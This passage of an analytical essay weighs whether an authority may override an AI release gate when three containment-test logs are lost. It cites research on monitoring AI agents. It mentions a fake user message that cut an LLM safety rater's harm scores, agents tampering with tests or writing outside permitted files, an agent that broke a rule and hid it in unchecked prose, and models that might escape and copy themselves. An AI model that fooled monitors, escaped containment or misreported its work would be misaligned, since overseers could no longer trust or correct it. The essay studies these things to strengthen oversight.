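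The people who wrote the rule could hardly have foreseen this situation. John Locke gave a similar reason in the seventeenth century for letting rulers act without the law's authority, and sometimes against it, for the public good. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) recounts his view that legislators could not anticipate everything a society might need and might be too slow to respond when the need arose.

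Delay can also kill people. In a trial of the AIDS drug AZT in 1986, 19 of the 137 patients who received a placebo had died by the time the organisers stopped the trial early, compared with one of the 145 who received the drug. American regulators approved AZT in March 1987, but before then they let doctors give it to more than 4,000 patients. A rule against any use before approval would have made those patients wait. This case supports exceptions a little more strongly than the director's does, because the trial had already produced strong evidence, whereas the director wants to act while some of the evidence is missing.

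A gate without appeal still relies on human judgment, because it gives the final word to whoever wrote the rule, who may have left the company and may never have thought about hospitals. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of institutions that govern AI, borrows a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, under which nobody should have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and those affected should be able to challenge, review and override decisions. A rule that allows no exceptions fails this test because the patients cannot challenge it. But the people whom an escaped model might harm need the same protection against the director, so an exception that the director alone decides would fail too.

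Finally, if exceptions are forbidden, people may make them anyway and hide them. Gross argues that governments facing a grave threat do whatever they think necessary, even if the law prohibits it. A director with no official way to release the model could press the testers to record the three lost runs as clean, much as Thiokol's managers reversed their advice before Challenger's launch. An official exception lets the director admit that the logs are missing. It also makes exceptions easier to request, and the thousands of waivers in the shuttle programme show how routine such requests can become. The case for exceptions therefore depends on how an organisation controls them, a problem lawyers have studied for much longer than AI developers have.

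### Breaking the rule openly

Gross describes two traditional ways constitutions deal with emergencies. Under "business as usual", the ordinary rules apply unchanged. Gross considers this naive or hypocritical, because governments depart from the rules in practice. Under "accommodation", courts and legislatures adjust the law to meet the crisis, but the adjustments tend to remain. A US Senate committee found in 1974 that nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation were still in force, after an almost continuous state of emergency since 1933.

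Gross proposes an "extra-legal measures" model instead. The law keeps its prohibition, which may be absolute. An official who believes that only a forbidden act can prevent a disaster may break the law, but must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act or condemn it. If the public condemns it, the official may have to resign, pay damages or face criminal charges. Even if the public ratifies it, the victims may still receive compensation.

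The model depends on a distinction Gross takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any available choice is free from serious wrongdoing. An official can choose the best course and still have done something wrong that they should answer for. When deciding, the official does not know whether the public will forgive the act, and Gross expects this uncertainty to discourage all but the most necessary violations.

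*Little v. Barreme*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1804, shows how the model can work. During hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the president to have ships stopped on their way to French ports. President Adams's order to the navy also covered ships coming from them. Captain George Little followed the order and seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged vessel that had left a French port. The court did not doubt Little's motives, but it held that the order could not make the seizure lawful, and he had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807, though the seizure remained illegal.

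Other officials waited much longer for forgiveness. In New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a judge's order and imprisoned the judge, who later fined him $1,000 for contempt of court. Congress took 29 years to repay the fine. An official who expected such a delay would have good reason to hesitate.

The deterrent disappears, however, if forgiveness becomes automatic. American courts can order federal officials to pay damages personally for violating the constitution, but Gross concedes that the government is now practically certain to reimburse them. He regards this as a fault in how the system works and defends the logic behind it. The fault is still serious, because the model has little else to restrain officials once they decide to act.

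Ratification can also come from the wrong people. David Dyzenhaus's *The Puzzle of Martial Law* examines the legal aftermath of an 1865 uprising in Jamaica, which the governor, Edward John Eyre, suppressed under martial law. Soldiers killed more than 400 people. The colony's legislature then passed an act protecting Eyre from legal claims. Eyre himself assented to the act, and an English court upheld it in 1870. The families of the dead had no real part in forgiving him. An AI company's board would be in a similar position if it reviewed the director's release, because the company would benefit while strangers bore much of the risk.

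### Powers conferred in advance

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the usual answers to a political crisis into two camps. Extralegalists such as Gross think a grave crisis requires a response outside the law. Legalists want the law to provide emergency powers and constrain them.

The political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino describe how such powers work in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), using the dictatorship of the Roman Republic as their model. When the Senate thought Rome was in danger, it asked the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. The dictator could set aside many ordinary legal protections, but only to end the danger, and had to leave office within six months. The people who recognised the emergency did not receive the extra powers, so they had less to gain from exaggerating it. Ferejohn and Pasquino note that modern democracies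 more often rely on ordinary statutes that give the executive temporary powers.

An AI developer could separate the roles in the same way. The head of security might declare that the attacks on hospitals amount to an emergency, and only then could the director consider a release. The separation would help only if the head of security did not work for the director.

Written emergency powers do not guarantee restraint. Horváth (2025) compared forty constitutions in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* and found that some regulate emergencies in detail while others barely address them. In *Constitutions of Exception*, Katz and McCubbins argue that clauses allowing a government to suspend the constitution threaten democratic stability. Such clauses often interrupt elections. Nothing comparable happens when a company waives a test requirement, but the clauses show that a procedure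 meant to prevent abuse can also make it legal.

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, Lazar criticises the idea that ordinary norms do not apply in a crisis. On that view, emergency powers cannot violate people's rights, because the rights are not in effect. A developer who reasoned this way would treat the 40-run rule as suspended during the attacks, and the director would have nothing to explain afterwards. But if the rule's purpose still matters and the model may still be dangerous, the director has a decision to explain.

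Another danger is that the constraints exist only on paper. In *Constitution of Law* (2006), Dyzenhaus distinguishes legal "black holes", where the law exempts officials from legal control altogether, for example by excluding judicial review, from "grey holes", where some controls exist but are so weak that officials can do as they please. An example of a grey hole is a tribunal that appears to check security decisions but whose procedures make it a rubber stamp. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse because the appearance of legality hides the lack of substance. He also thinks that American proposals after the attacks of September 2001 ended up supporting Carl Schmitt, the fascist legal theorist who held that law cannot govern an emergency. He argues, against Schmitt, that the rule of law can survive even when the political order is under great stress.

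Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, replied that black and grey holes are built into American administrative law and cannot be eliminated in practice. According to the summary in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, Vermeule finds grey holes where courts apply flexible standards, such as "reasonableness" and "good cause", with extra deference to the government during a crisis. He may be right about a whole legal system, which must handle every kind of emergency. A developer writing an exception to a single gate has an easier task. The developer can replace "good cause" with a short list of conditions, such as an attack in progress that the model has been shown to stop, and can publish how often reviewers refuse a request.

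### Permission beforehand or excuse afterwards

The dispute over torture warrants is an extreme case of the choice between the two approaches. Suppose the police are holding someone who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping centre. They are certain that the prisoner knows where it is and that only torture will make the prisoner reveal it in time. Gross acknowledges that every element of this story can be challenged, including the police's certainty, but the example isolates the question of how the law should treat an exception.

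Alan Dershowitz, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) that the police would use torture in such a case whatever the law said. He therefore wanted them to apply to a judge for a warrant first, so that someone outside the investigation would have to examine the evidence and the public would know who had authorised what. Dershowitz expected the requirement to reduce the amount of torture, because officials could no longer rely on everyone ignoring it.

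The judge Richard Posner replied that officials would test the limits of any rule permitting torture, and that the practice would probably become routine once the law allowed it. He preferred to keep the ban and trust officials to break it in a desperate case. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), argued that the ban stands for a wider commitment that law should not operate through brutality, and that permitting torture, even under a warrant, would weaken the other rules that rest on it.

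A judge also might not refuse many warrants. The American court that hears requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance turned down almost none of the more than 10,000 applications it decided before 2002. The government may have withdrawn or improved its weaker applications, so this record does not prove that the court approved requests without scrutiny. But a judge who hears only from the government, in secret, is poorly placed to find mistakes.

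In 1987 an official Israeli commission accepted that interrogators could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure", on the basis of the defence of necessity, which can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The security service then worked under general instructions that allowed certain methods in advance. In 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that the service had no authority to use methods such as violent shaking or forcing prisoners to crouch in painful positions. An interrogator charged with a crime might still plead necessity, but the court held that this defence could not support instructions issued in advance, because it concerns what one person did in one unforeseen situation. The court left open whether the legislature could grant such a power by statute.

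The judgment kept the prohibition clearer than a warrant would have, but the review afterwards was weak. Within weeks, the attorney general explained when he would consider not prosecuting, so interrogators again had some idea in advance of what the state would excuse. In 2009, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the case, reported that more than 600 complaints since 2001 had led to no criminal investigations. Interrogators therefore had little reason to fear the uncertainty that Gross relies on.

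Excusing a violation afterwards preserves a prohibition better than issuing a warrant beforehand, as long as the people who break it face a real risk of punishment. The act remains a violation, and nobody can later cite an official permission as a precedent. But the judgment comes after the harm, while a warrant allows someone to say no when a refusal can still protect the victim.

That weakness matters more for a release gate than for the bomb. The director probably has days rather than minutes, so an independent person could examine the request before the release. Punishing the director afterward would not bring back an escaped model. A release also doesn't need the moral stigma that critics want to keep attached to torture, since releasing a model is normally lawful and the 40-run rule exists to make it safe. It is better to require permission beforehand without promising immunity. The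 permission would record that the developer had not met the requirement, and a later review could still find that the director had misused the power. Unlike Dershowitz's warrant, which would make the act lawful, this permission would only let the director go ahead and answer for it.

### What makes an exception accountable

Rost takes a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Others must be able to find out what the decision-maker did, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. An exception needs several more specific elements to meet these conditions. In the hospital example they could look like this:

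| Element | What it would require | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named decider | The director signs personally, not "the management team" | Several people each blaming the others |
| Stated reason | The director writes down why waiting is worse and what nobody knows about the three lost runs | A justification invented after the event |
| Limited scope | Only the affected hospitals receive access, and only for repairing the flaw | A general release presented as an emergency measure |
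| Expiry | Access ends after 14 days unless someone makes a new decision | A temporary exception that becomes permanent |
| Notice to those at risk | The developer tells the hospitals about the missing logs and publishes a notice for everyone else | Exposing people to a danger they know nothing about |
| Independent review | People outside the project examine the decision by a fixed date | The director judging the director's own decision |
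| Consequences | The reviewers can end the release and take away the director's power to make exceptions | Exceptions that cost the decider nothing |

The elements depend on one another. Naming the decider does little if nobody reviews the decision, and a reviewer cannot judge the reasons if the director wrote only "urgent business need". Hospital trials have tested whether requiring reasons makes people more careful. An end date also needs someone to enforce it, or the exception may persist, as forgotten waivers did in the shuttle programme.

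Notice is the hardest element to provide. The hospitals can refuse access after learning about the lost runs, but the model might also copy itself to computers owned by strangers, who cannot refuse. Their silence after a public notice is not consent. The notice does let outside experts object before the 14 days are over, which is a reason to publish it at the start.

Reviewers should judge the decision by what the director knew when making it. If they look mainly at how the release turned out, whether a director keeps the power to make exceptions will depend more on luck than on care.

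### A worked design for city systems

The most detailed design among these proposals concerns automated systems in cities. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, sets out who may interrupt the software that controls traffic lights, heating in public buildings and the distribution of electricity. The plan has three levels:

- An engineer on duty may pause the software for up to four hours when there is an immediate danger.
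- A city official may pause it for up to 72 hours when measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross agreed limits.
- A civic board that includes community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days when the problem is serious, persistent or systemic.

Numerical limits trigger the override. For fairness, the system measures the harm to a protected group relative to that group's normal demand, then divides it by the same figure for everyone else. With Mushkani's illustrative setting, a ratio of 1.2 or more triggers an override. Other triggers are a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 per hour and 30 minutes of lost accessibility within a day. The override replaces the software with a fallback that engineers have tested in advance, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

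The design has most of the elements of an accountable exception. Each level of override has an authorised decision-maker and a time limit. Every override requires a log, a public notice and a report afterwards, and the civic board publishes annual statistics. Any resident may ask for an override, but only the city official or the board can grant the two longer ones.

Mushkani tested the plan in simulations with artificial data. In a power shortage, the fairness ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69 while total undelivered electricity stayed at 76.51 megawatt-hours. In a community centre, an override spared older visitors two hours of cold and used 77 more kilowatt-hours, about 1 per cent of the building's consumption. In a traffic simulation, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds. The rules can work as intended in a simple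 model, but no officials took part, so the simulations cannot show whether officials would use the powers wisely.

One of the formal guarantees needs a further condition. Mushkani argues that a fallback that keeps the fairness ratio within the limit at every moment will also keep it within the limit over the whole period. This does not follow when the groups use electricity at different times. Suppose everyone loses 10 per cent of their supply in the morning and 90 per cent in the evening. A group that needs nine-tenths of its electricity in the evening loses 82 per cent overall, while a group with the opposite pattern loses 18 per cent. The ratio is 1 at each moment but about 4.6 for the day.

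All three of Mushkani's override levels stop the software, either by pausing it or by replacing it with a tested fallback. None lets a system proceed after failing a check. The design includes a go/no-go gate before deployment, which requires the city's approval and a public notice, but gives nobody the power to bypass it.

The director can copy the paperwork of this design but not its main protection, which is a tested fallback. An engineer who stops the traffic software switches to something that other engineers have already tested, so Mushkani can sensibly allow the engineer to act before the full evidence is available. The director would switch to a model whose test is incomplete. Expiry is also a weaker safeguard for the director's release. The usual traffic software resumes after a four-hour pause and little has changed, but when a 14-day release ends, the developer can close the hospitals'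 access without being able to recall a copy of the model that has already escaped.

### When overriding pays

A small model shows what an authority would have to achieve for overrides to do more good than harm. Of the actions that a gate holds back, suppose that a share *p* would in fact be safe. The authority releases a share *a* of the safe actions and a share *b* of the unsafe ones. Compared with waiting, each safe release gains *B* and each unsafe release loses *L*. Overrides pay only if

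*p* · *a* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *b* · *L*.

Let *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0.8, *B* = 1 and *L* = 20. Out of 1,000 held actions, 900 are safe, and the authority releases 720 of them for a gain of 720. If *b* = 0.4, it also releases 40 of the 100 unsafe actions for a loss of 800, so a gate with no override would do better. If *b* = 0.2, the loss falls to 400 and the overrides produce a net gain of 320. The gain and loss are equal at *b* = 0.36.

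Nine in ten of the held actions are safe, but approving all of them would gain 0.90 and lose 2.00. To break even, the authority has to be at least 2.2 times as likely to release a safe action as an unsafe one. A director who approves requests at random, or in order of commercial value, will not reach that ratio unless commercial value happens to correlate with safety.

Pressure can make overrides do more harm than good even when it leads the authority to approve more safe actions. If the director becomes more willing to say yes, *a* might rise from 0.8 to 0.95 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.5. The gain would grow to about 0.86, but the loss would grow to 1.00. Teams may also stop finishing their tests because they expect an override, which could lower *p*, the safe share of what reaches the gate, from 0.9 to 0.8. A director with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 would then gain 0.64 and lose 0.80 without judging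 requests any worse than before.

An organisation cannot easily tell from results which kind of director it has. About 2.7 per cent of the releases are unsafe when *b* = 0.2, and about 5.3 per cent when *b* = 0.4. After 20 overrides, the better director has a 58 per cent chance of having made no unsafe releases, and the worse one has a 34 per cent chance. Reviewers therefore need to examine the reasons for each decision, and could also test the director on past cases whose outcomes the director does not know.

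The size of *L* matters as much as the director's judgment. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, overrides do more harm than good on average once *L* exceeds 36. If *L* were 1,000, overrides would be worthwhile only if the authority released no more than about one in 139 of the unsafe actions, and few people could show that they judge so well under pressure. If the possible loss has no upper limit but the gain does, any error rate above zero is too high.

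A large benefit can change the result, and keeping hospitals open might be worth far more than an ordinary release. Restricting the model to the affected hospitals can also reduce the loss, *L*, because fewer people will suffer when it gives wrong answers. But the restriction does little to limit the loss if the model can leave its environment and copy itself elsewhere, and the three lost runs were part of the test for that danger.

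## Permitting the action without changing the finding

Under the third position, an authority may permit an action that the gate has not passed, but may not upgrade the safety finding. The director of the AI developer could release the model to the hospitals for 14 days, but the record would still show containment as unresolved, because authorising the release does not recover the three lost logs. American regulators make a similar distinction when they authorise a drug for emergency use without approving it.

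A developer can combine this rule with either of the other positions, because it concerns only the verdict and does not determine whether or when a release may go ahead without a pass.

### A rule against promotion

Let *E* be the evidence from the check and *A* the acts of authority, such as signatures, votes and declarations of emergency. The verdict *v* and the permission *d* are then:

- *v* = *f*(*E*), where *v* is pass, fail or unresolved;
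- *d* = *g*(*v*, *A*), where *d* is permit or block.

The rule against promotion is that *A* does not appear in the first line, so two cases with the same evidence must have the same verdict, even if the whole board has signed in one and nobody has signed in the other. A hard invariant and an accountable exception use the same function *f* but differ in *g*. Under a hard invariant, *g* returns "block" unless *v* is a pass. Under an accountable exception, *g* may return "permit" for an unresolved verdict if *A* contains a valid exception.

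An authority can still change the verdict by gathering new evidence. If the director orders three new runs, the verdict becomes a pass if all three are clean and a fail if the model escapes in any of them.

Auditors can test whether an organisation follows the rule. They take the evidence, remove every signature and emergency flag, and work out the verdict again. If the new verdict is weaker than the recorded one, someone has raised the recorded verdict without the evidence to support it. NASA's O-ring record would have failed this test in January 1986, when an entry listed the problem as closed while engineers were still looking for a fix. The flight certificate for Discovery in 2006 would have passed, because the two officials' "no-go" stayed on it after the administrator overruled them.

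*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a test in which a claim of authority reached the language model that produced the safety finding. The model rated the danger of an AI agent's actions out of ten, and the system halted any action rated 3 or higher until a person decided whether to allow it. When the system's own researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the rating fell below 3, although the action was as harmful as before.

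### Logics with a value for missing information

The function *f* has to combine 40 results, some of them missing. In the 1930s, the logician Stephen Kleene worked out suitable rules for a logic in which statements can be true, false or unknown. "*P* and *Q*" is true if both parts are true, false if either part is false, and unknown otherwise. With 37 clean runs and three unknown ones, the statement "all 40 runs were clean" is unknown. One recorded escape would make it false even if the developer had lost every other log. Filling in an unknown part can make an unknown statement true or false, but it never changes a statement that is already true or false. The testers can therefore report a fail as soon as they see an escape, but they have to wait for the last log before reporting a pass.

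Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, used a similar scheme to judge 6,560 runs of AI agents that worked with files, web pages and other tools. They called a run unsafe if any warning sign they had specified appeared. If none appeared, they called the run safe only when the records were good enough to support that verdict, and inconclusive when records were missing. They judged task completion separately, and in 4,344 runs the agent finished its task but behaved unsafely.

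Engineers face the same problem when they monitor a program that is still running. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes a monitor for conditions written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. After seeing only part of a run, the monitor returns "true" if the condition will hold however the run continues, "false" if no continuation could satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

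Some conditions can never reach "true" in such a scheme. A single escape makes "The model never leaves its environment" false, but no number of clean runs can make it true, because the model could escape in the next one. A gate that required this condition to be true would never open. The developer's rule instead requires 40 clean runs, which testers can achieve. Even a genuine pass therefore establishes only that those 40 runs were clean, and reporting it as "the model cannot escape" slightly overstates the result.

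Conflicting evidence can also leave a verdict unresolved. Belnap's logic, which *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) applies to computer permissions, has four values: true, false, lack of information and too much information (a conflict). It ranks them by truth and by knowledge. The truth ranking puts "false" lowest and "true" highest. The knowledge ranking puts "lack of information" lowest, with "true" and "false" both above it and neither above the other. Changing "unresolved" to "pass" for the lost logs moves the verdict up the knowledge ranking, but a signature cannot add knowledge.

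The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon produced a conflict of this kind between the readings from two pipes. Repeating three runs would fill the gap left by lost logs, but more readings from the same two pipes would probably not have resolved the conflict. Someone had to find out why the readings differed. The record should therefore give the reason a finding is unresolved, because the word "unresolved" alone doesn't distinguish missing data from conflicting data.

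The facts that justify a permission can be uncertain too. Hospitals and other organisations use "break-glass" rules, which let a person override a computer's refusal of access if they accept certain duties, such as explaining themselves later. *Rumpole* (Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman, 2014) criticises earlier languages for writing such rules because they assume there is no emergency whenever evidence of one is missing. The paper's language, also called Rumpole, distinguishes between knowing that there is no emergency and not knowing whether there is one. In the doctoral thesis that introduced the language, Marinovic proposed that a gap in knowledge could lead to stricter duties or bring more people into the decision.

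The director may, for instance, be unsure whether the attacks on the hospitals are still going on. A rule in the style of Rumpole could let the director act alone if someone has confirmed that they are, require a second person and a shorter release if nobody knows, and forbid the release if the attacks have ended. Uncertainty about the attacks would then affect the permission but not the verdict on containment.

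### When work may proceed on an unresolved item

Several designs from 2026 apply parts of this rule to AI systems. In all of them, an unresolved check stays unresolved after someone approves the action, but they differ on whether anyone may proceed without resolving it.

The Assurance Spine, from Koch's *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), is a set of rules for deciding when engineering work by AI agents may move to its next stage, such as release or manufacture. It separates five decisions that people often call by the same name:

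| Decision | What it does | How it could apply to the lost logs |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time | The developer drops the 40-run requirement for this 14-day release |
| Concession | Accepts a known departure from the requirement in one case | The developer accepts this model with 37 logs |
| Dispensation | Changes when an obligation is due, but not its content | The developer releases the model now and must complete the three runs within a month |
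| Residual-risk acceptance | Accepts the possible consequences without treating a failed check as passed | A named person accepts the harm that an escape could cause |
| Deferral | Leaves the work unresolved and authorises nothing | The release waits |

A dispensation suits the hospital case better than a waiver, because the developer can repeat the runs in a month and would still be required to do so. Koch also lists using a deferral or a risk acceptance in place of a waiver among the errors that tests of such a system should catch. The director therefore could not skip the check just by accepting the risk.

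Under Koch's rules, work can proceed on an unresolved mandatory item only if a valid and current exception covers it, and the gate then reports "waived, not pass". In the notation above, "waived" describes the permission *d*, so the verdict needs its own field. Otherwise, a waiver granted after a known escape would look the same as one granted after a lost log.

Koch also limits what each source of evidence can establish. A system that runs software tests cannot show that a person gave approval, and a list of components cannot show that a product meets its requirements. Any claim beyond what the source's profile allows does not count. Under the same principle, the director's signature would not count as evidence about containment.

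Nobody may waive these four controls: identity, the integrity of the decision record, the link between a decision and the exact version it concerns, and the integrity of the gate. Anyone who could waive the integrity of the record could also erase the waiver. The third position therefore has an absolute rule of its own, but that rule protects the record and still allows exceptions for the action. Koch has shown that software can encode these rules, but has not tested whether they reduce defects in real products.

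Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract is stricter. It applies to each important action of a running AI agent, and every mandatory gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail or ⊥ for unknown. The agent may act only if the policy has selected that action and every mandatory gate returns 1. Otherwise it must retry, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop. Asking a person does not clear the failure. A qualified reviewer must resolve it or "assume authority under a recorded policy".

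The last phrase sounds like an exception, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the contract. After a reviewer approves an action, the system has to check every gate again, and an unknown result still blocks the action. A reviewer who cannot supply the missing evidence therefore seems unable to let the action proceed, unless the policy makes the reviewer's approval part of what a gate checks. One of Zabolotnii's gates works this way, passing if an action is within the agent's limits or if a required review has approved it. This is reasonable for a gate that checks permission. But if the developer built its containment gate the same way, the director's signature would turn an unresolved verdict into a pass.

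*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "silent epistemic promotion", meaning that a published claim looks better supported than the full record justifies. In the paper's example, someone approves one version of a claim, an edit changes its meaning, and the evidence and approval still refer to the old version. The documents are all genuine, but they no longer describe the same claim.

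The proposed PAC-2026 rules impose six obligations on anyone who publishes such a claim. The check on each obligation ends in proof, a counterexample or a finding that nobody can verify the point, and publication is allowed only if all six end in proof. A signature alone is not enough, and strong evidence on one obligation cannot make up for a gap in another. However, an honest "not measured" can satisfy the obligation to disclose what the publisher measured. The developer could therefore publish "37 clean runs, three not measured" but not "40 clean runs".

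This approach reduces the claim so that no waiver is needed, which works well for publications. It would not help the director much, because the danger to the hospitals comes from what the model does, however modestly the developer describes it. Tiltack and colleagues checked their rules by exploring 110,764 safe states in ten simplified models, and the models also detected the violations in 76 deliberately unsafe configurations. They have not tested the rules in the field or shown how often silent promotion occurs.

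*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system for AI-assisted programming in which anyone, including an AI agent, may request a waiver, but only a person may grant one. Each waiver has an owner and an expiry date. Work can continue while the waiver is open, but the affected part of the program cannot reach the status "verified". If the waiver expires, the gate blocks the work. Grabowski argues for an official way to record such requests because, in an early run, an agent broke a rule and described what it had done in prose that no gate checked. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the claim that people hide exceptions when they have no official way to make them.

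The designs differ partly because they cover different kinds of work. A running agent can often refresh a stale document and try again, so Zabolotnii's strict rule may cause little delay. An engineering project may have to wait weeks for a missing test, which makes Koch's exceptions more valuable. Neither consideration settles the hospital case, but the developer can follow the rule against promotion whichever way it decides.

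### Scores that hide a failed check

Promotion can also happen through arithmetic when a gate adds its checks into a single score, because good results on some checks can make up for a failed or missing result on another. In the example with 37 clean runs, a score of 92.5 per cent counted as a weak pass.

Zabolotnii compared a scoring rule with separate gates on 174 constructed cases of an AI coding agent proposing a change to a file. Half the cases contained a violation and half were harmless controls. The rules were supposed to block 63 of the violations and send the other 24 to a person for review. Both used the same three warning signals, which covered writing outside the permitted files, putting secrets such as passwords in the change, and tampering with tests. The separate gates refused a change if any signal was on.

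The scoring rule gave the signals weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocked a change when the total reached 0.6. Zabolotnii took these settings from a software vendor's published example. Since no single signal reaches 0.6, a change with one clear violation goes through. The rule admitted 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. The seven it blocked each triggered two signals, for a total of 0.70.

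Zabolotnii then searched for the best settings after seeing the cases. With a threshold of 0.05, the scoring rule made the same decision as the gates in every case, because any one signal is enough for a refusal when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. A change that sets off only one signal is permitted if the threshold is higher than that signal's weight. A score is therefore safe in this setting only when the weights do not allow one result to compensate for another.

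The result is less favourable to the gates than it first appears. In the first run, they admitted seven of the 24 changes that needed review. After Zabolotnii corrected them, they admitted none, but they were tested on the same cases that had revealed the fault. They also refused two of the 87 harmless changes.

To get a fairer test, Zabolotnii had another company's AI model write 124 new cases. He gave it the policy and a public description of the gates, but not their code or any results. The gates and the tuned scoring rule each admitted 35 of the 79 violations in this set. Some of these admissions were arguably not failures, such as 11 placeholder passwords that the detector ignores on purpose. When Zabolotnii excluded the violations that the gates were not designed to catch, the gates had admitted 16 of the remaining 62, or about 26 per cent.

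In these cases the gates lacked a detector for the violation, so *f* returned a pass although nobody with authority had interfered. The rule against promotion protects a verdict from people who want a different one, but it cannot correct a poor check. The experiment also has limits. Zabolotnii designed both the gates and the first set of cases, all the cases were artificial and came from one kind of work, and the signals were either on or off. The experiment does not show how often real scoring systems fail, or what losses refusals cause in practice.

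### AI judges that pick a side

Language models may promote a verdict without pressure from a director. *Cherry-pick Override* measures how often they do so in fact-checking. The models read a claim and the evidence on it, then chose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". In one example, the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen in healthy people, but it raised a concern about some patients with lung disease. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 96 per cent.

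The panel picked a side on 28 of 150 claims (18.7 per cent) that the dataset labelled as conflicting. Four newer models, each tested alone, did so on 21.3 to 48.0 per cent. The instructions explained when to use "conflicting", told the models not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three worked examples. With neutral instructions that only named the four labels, the newer models picked a side on about 59 to 64 per cent.

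The panel made the same error when evidence was missing, which is closer to the case of the lost logs. It picked a side on six of the 35 claims that the dataset labelled as lacking enough evidence. In a separate conversation, two of the models recognised that the evidence was two-sided for about two-thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. For those claims, they had the information needed for the right verdict but returned a different one. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which no independent reviewers confirmed, so they could be too high or too low.

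If the developer asks a language model to read the test report and fill in the verdict, promotion may happen before the director sees the form. An ordinary program can count the logs for the 40 runs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for more complicated checks. Language models propose the checks, run them and review the evidence, but a fixed program determines the verdict and never counts a failed or unavailable check as a pass.

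In a test on 36 programming tasks, each with both successful and failed recorded attempts, the system ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 tasks. A method that used the same language model to assign scores did so on 24. This was a small test of choosing between attempts, and it does not show that the system would be reliable enough for a release gate. It does suggest that verdicts need not be less accurate when the language model doesn't decide them.

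### Two records of the same release

Suppose the director approves the 14-day release. The developer could record the decision in either of these ways:

| Entry | Record that promotes the finding | Record that leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Containment verdict | Pass | Unresolved |
| Evidence | Containment testing complete | 37 clean runs, no escape seen, three logs lost for an unknown reason |
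| Requirement of 40 logged runs | Met | Not met; dispensation for one month |
| Decision | Approved | Permitted as an exception |
| Reason | Ready for release | Attacks on hospitals; repeat runs impossible for a month |
| Limits | 14 days | 14 days, affected hospitals only |
| Work still owed | None | Three logged runs and an explanation of the loss |

A year later, an engineer planning a wider release reads the file. From the record that promotes the finding, the engineer would infer that all 40 runs were clean and put the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of an escape at about 7.2 per cent per run. The other record would show how much that limit depends on the missing logs. It is about 7.8 per cent if the developer lost them at random, but about 18 per cent if the model escaped in all three runs. The engineer would then know to repeat the runs or find out why the logs disappeared.

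The difference would matter even more if someone found a copy of the model on an outside computer. An investigator who trusted the promoted record would rule out an escape during testing and look elsewhere, while one who had the other record would see the three lost runs as an obvious place to start. The Columbia accident investigators could count the components under waiver because NASA had recorded the waivers as waivers. The count would have been much harder if NASA had marked those components as meeting their requirements.

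Leaving the finding unchanged in the record does not show that the release was wise. The finding should not change to "pass" if the 14 days end without an accident in the hospitals, since that is not evidence about the lost runs. It changes when somebody completes the missing work.

Promoting unresolved verdicts to passes also makes the genuine passes less informative. Suppose 100 checks produce 80 genuine passes and 20 unresolved verdicts, with hidden faults in 1 per cent of the passes and 10 per cent of the unresolved cases. If someone promotes half of the unresolved cases, the files will show 90 passes. Their average chance of a fault is (80 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.10) / 90, or 2 per cent, twice the rate for the genuine passes. Later readers cannot tell which ten were promoted, so they have to trust all 90 less.

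### Whether anyone acts on the difference

A sceptic could reply that marking an unresolved verdict "waived" is useless if every later decision is the same as it would be for a pass. A sales team may look only for permission to ship, and a computer program may accept any status except "fail".

In the shuttle programme, for example, NASA labelled its waivers correctly and kept flying, so the labels were more useful to investigators after the Columbia accident than to the crew.

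Software can enforce the label. In Grabowski's system, an open waiver keeps a part from becoming "verified", and a larger component cannot become "verified" until all its parts have. Sun and colleagues similarly give each intermediate claim a status no stronger than that of the weakest claim it relies on. If the AI developer followed this approach, it could not count the hospital release as a containment pass for a later product built on the same model.

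Under this remedy, one open item at the bottom of a large system could keep hundreds of components from becoming "verified", which would give their owners a strong motive to promote that item. The developer could reduce that pressure by letting some later work proceed under exceptions that list the unresolved item. But a label that never stops or changes anything is useful only as a record of what happened.

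### Control over the criteria

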